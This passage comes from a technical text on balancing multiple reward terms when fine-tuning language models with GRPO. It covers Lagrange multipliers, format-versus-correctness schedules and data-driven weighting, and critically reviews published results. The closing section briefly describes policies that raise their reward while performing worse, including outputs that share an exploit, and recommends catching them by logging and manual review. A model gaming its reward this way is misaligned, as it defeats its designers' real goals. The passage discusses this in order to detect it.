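*CAPO* (2026) keeps one multiplier per requirement but uses them to improve an agent's system prompt instead of training the agent. In its experiments, methods with fixed penalties, including GRPO, failed to keep the agents within their limits across all domains, while CAPO succeeded. One explanation is that the penalty needed to meet a limit differs between domains. Tuning the fixed penalties separately for each domain might narrow the gap.

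Girgis and colleagues tested their method on a grid world, driving and mathematical reasoning. They report that the method kept to the limits better than the alternatives while task performance stayed the same or improved.

### When the model cannot meet the requirement

Suppose at least 5% of records will always be invalid because they exceed the model's length limit. With the numbers above, λ rises by at least 0.15 at every update, or at least 15 over 100 updates. In plain GRPO, a multiplier that large gives accuracy little influence in groups that contain an invalid record.

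Girgis and colleagues keep the multipliers from growing without limit by making them and the weight of the main reward add up to 1. But a requirement that the model cannot meet would then push the weight of the main reward towards 0. Capping λ, as in the work on budget-aware agents, avoids both problems, but once λ reaches the cap it is a fixed weight and the guarantee no longer applies.

If a multiplier keeps rising while the failure rate stays flat, the model may be unable to meet the limit. The designer can relax the limit, shorten the records or, for syntax, use constrained decoding and drop the syntax requirement.

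### Changing weights on a schedule

Some designers reward format heavily at first and shift the emphasis to content later. *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that call tools over several turns. During training, the maximum format reward falls from 3 to 2, while the maximum correctness reward rises from 2 to 3. A length term adds at most 1, and the program divides the sum by 3, so the highest possible reward is 2 throughout.

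The schedule reverses a trade-off between format and correctness. Ignoring length, a wholly wrong call in perfect format scores 1 at the start, while a correct call in the wrong format scores 0.67. By the end, the two scores are swapped. The reversal matters only if the program can still read a call whose format is wrong.

Fission-GRPO's main innovation is to turn failed tool calls into new training prompts that include an error message. On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, this raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter model from 42.75% to 46.75%. With the same generic message for every error, accuracy was 44%. The other experiments varied how often the model practised recovering from errors and how much computation it used. No experiment compared the weight schedule with fixed weights, so the gain isn't evidence that changing the weights helps.

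*ToolRL* does test schedules. Its standard reward gives up to 1 point for format and between −3 and 3 for correctness. The researchers compared it with three alternatives:

- In the equal version, the maximum for correctness is 1, the same as for format.
- The two-stage version uses these equal maximums for 30 steps. It then restores correctness to its full range and halves the format reward.
- The gradual version starts with equal ranges and moves steadily towards correctness.

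The table gives overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

| Model | Standard | Equal | Two-stage | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 46.20% | 39.47% | 38.85% | 45.71% |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 52.98% | 51.76% | 50.66% | 53.81% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 44.10% | 42.47% | 41.33% | 46.85% |

*ToolRL* concludes that gradual changes help and abrupt ones hurt. The gradual schedule beat the standard reward on two of three models, but only Llama gained more than a point.

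The versions also end with different balances between correctness and format. The range for correctness is six times the range for format in the standard reward, 12 times at the end of the two-stage schedule and, according to the published formula, only three times at the end of the gradual one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of how fast the weights change from the effect of their final values.

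### Letting the training data set the weights

A designer who fixes a schedule in advance has to predict which term the model will learn first. *ToolRL* set its first stage at 30 steps because the format score usually rose sharply during that time. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used the same two terms, but correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps and format improved mainly after that. A schedule that favoured format early would have been badly timed for that run.

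Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting recalculates the weights at each step from the scores in the current batch. It weights each term in proportion to its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of its scores divided by their mean), so terms on which the outputs still differ widely get more weight. If a term's scores can be negative, the method first shifts them to make them positive.

Suppose half the invoice outputs have the wrapper. The format score then has a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 1. If accuracy has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its coefficient is 0.125. Dividing each coefficient by their sum gives format a weight of 0.89 and accuracy a weight of 0.11. If 99.9% of outputs have the wrapper and the accuracy figures stay the same, the weight for format falls to about 0.2.

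In plain GRPO, this can worsen an existing imbalance. With equal weights, format has five times the influence of accuracy in the first batch because its standard deviation is five times as large. The new weights raise this to 40 times. Later, when almost every output has the wrapper, they reduce the influence of format, as intended.

The coefficient is also much higher for checks that outputs rarely pass than for checks they rarely fail. A check that 5% of outputs pass has a coefficient of 4.4, and one that 95% pass has a coefficient of 0.23, although both have the same standard deviation. This may suit a skill the model has yet to learn, but it is less suitable for a rare but serious fault, such as an invented bank account number, because the term loses weight as the fault becomes rarer. He and colleagues allow designers to multiply in fixed priority weights, which can compensate.

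On tool calls, the method raised the smaller model's accuracy by 0.98 points over GRPO and 0.20 over GDPO. For the larger model, the gains were 0.08 and 1.04 points. Each accuracy figure is an average over four evaluations, which reduces noise from testing but not from training. The method adds almost no computation, but gains this small are weak evidence that it is better than well-chosen fixed weights.

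Lu and colleagues use gradients instead. For term i, let gi be the gradient, i.e., the change in the model's parameters that would raise that term fastest. The program computes

Ii = gi · (sum of the gradients of all terms)

and multiplies the term's weight by exp(η·Ii/μ), where η sets the step size and μ limits how far the weights move. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A term gains weight if its gradient is large or agrees with the others. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 0) for accuracy and (−0.5, 1) for conciseness. Their sum is (1.5, 1), so I is 3 for accuracy and 0.25 for conciseness. If η/μ is 0.1, equal weights become 0.57 and 0.43.

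In Lu and colleagues' GRPO runs, the weight for conciseness fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. The policy reached 83.6% accuracy, matching the most accurate fixed weighting in the second experiment, with answers of 650 tokens instead of 831. It also reached its best trade-offs in fewer steps. But the fixed weights in the first experiment had already reached 83.7% accuracy with 650 tokens, so most of the apparent gain may come from training settings that suited the fixed weights badly. Lu and colleagues report limited gains for models in which shorter answers always reduced accuracy.

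Their simpler method keeps the designer's weights and multiplies every reward in a training step by the same factor, which ranges from 0.5 to 2 and rises when the latest checkpoint extends the Pareto front. With GRPO and the highest accuracy weight, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and answers became 82 tokens shorter. With the lowest accuracy weight, answers became 81 tokens longer.

If their program divides by the group's standard deviation, as is usual, this factor should largely cancel. The policies with and without it would then have had nearly the same training signal, and these differences would mostly be noise. The factor can affect the two other algorithms they tested, which do not normally divide by the standard deviation.

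### Whether a moving reward has an optimum

A fixed reward has a definite set of best policies, but if the weights keep changing, the best policies may change too. The designer then can't say what the finished policy was supposed to maximise. The usual reply is that if the schedule ends and training continues for long enough, the optimum is the one for the final weights, and the earlier weights only affect how the policy reaches it.

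The reply is right about the optimum, but *ToolRL* suggests that the weights used early in training can matter a great deal. Its two-stage runs used equal maximums for only about the first quarter of training, yet their final accuracy was within 1.2 points of the runs that used them throughout. The smallest model became poor at recognising when none of the available tools fitted the request, scoring 16% with equal maximums and 11% with the two-stage schedule, compared with 56% with the standard reward. Early training may have taught the model to call a tool every time, and the later weights did not undo the habit.

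The reply also weakens Lu and colleagues' argument that dynamic weights can reach parts of the Pareto front that fixed weights miss. A policy may pass through such a point while the weights are changing, but once they settle, training again optimises it for an ordinary weighted sum. To keep the policy, the designer would have to stop training at the right checkpoint.

A Lagrange multiplier changes the weight during training while the goal stays fixed, so the designer can check at any time whether the policy meets the requirement and how accurate it is. Weights that depend only on how much the scores vary provide no such target, so the designer needs a separate measure to decide when to stop.

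### Checks for every method

Whichever method the designer uses, the program should log each term separately. If accuracy has a weight of 4 and validity a weight of 1, a rise in validity from 60% to 100% adds 0.4 to the average reward. Accuracy could fall by nine points at the same time, and the total would still rise. Logging how much each term varies within groups, and any changes to weights or multipliers, also helps.

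The designer should also test the policy on a measure outside the reward, such as the share of invoices that an accountant can post without corrections, because a policy can earn a higher reward and still perform worse. In *ToolRL*, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model that had first learned from 400 worked examples earned higher rewards during GRPO than one that started without them, but it scored 46.4% on the function-calling benchmark, compared with 53.0% for the other model. If the designer uses the outside measure to choose between many weightings, the final test needs a separate set of invoices.

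Finally, someone should read the highest-scoring outputs, since training makes these more common. If 5% of them contain the same exploit, a random sample of 60 from this group has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. Comparing the scores of each bad record and a better one for the same invoice, as described earlier, then shows whether to change the weights or the terms.
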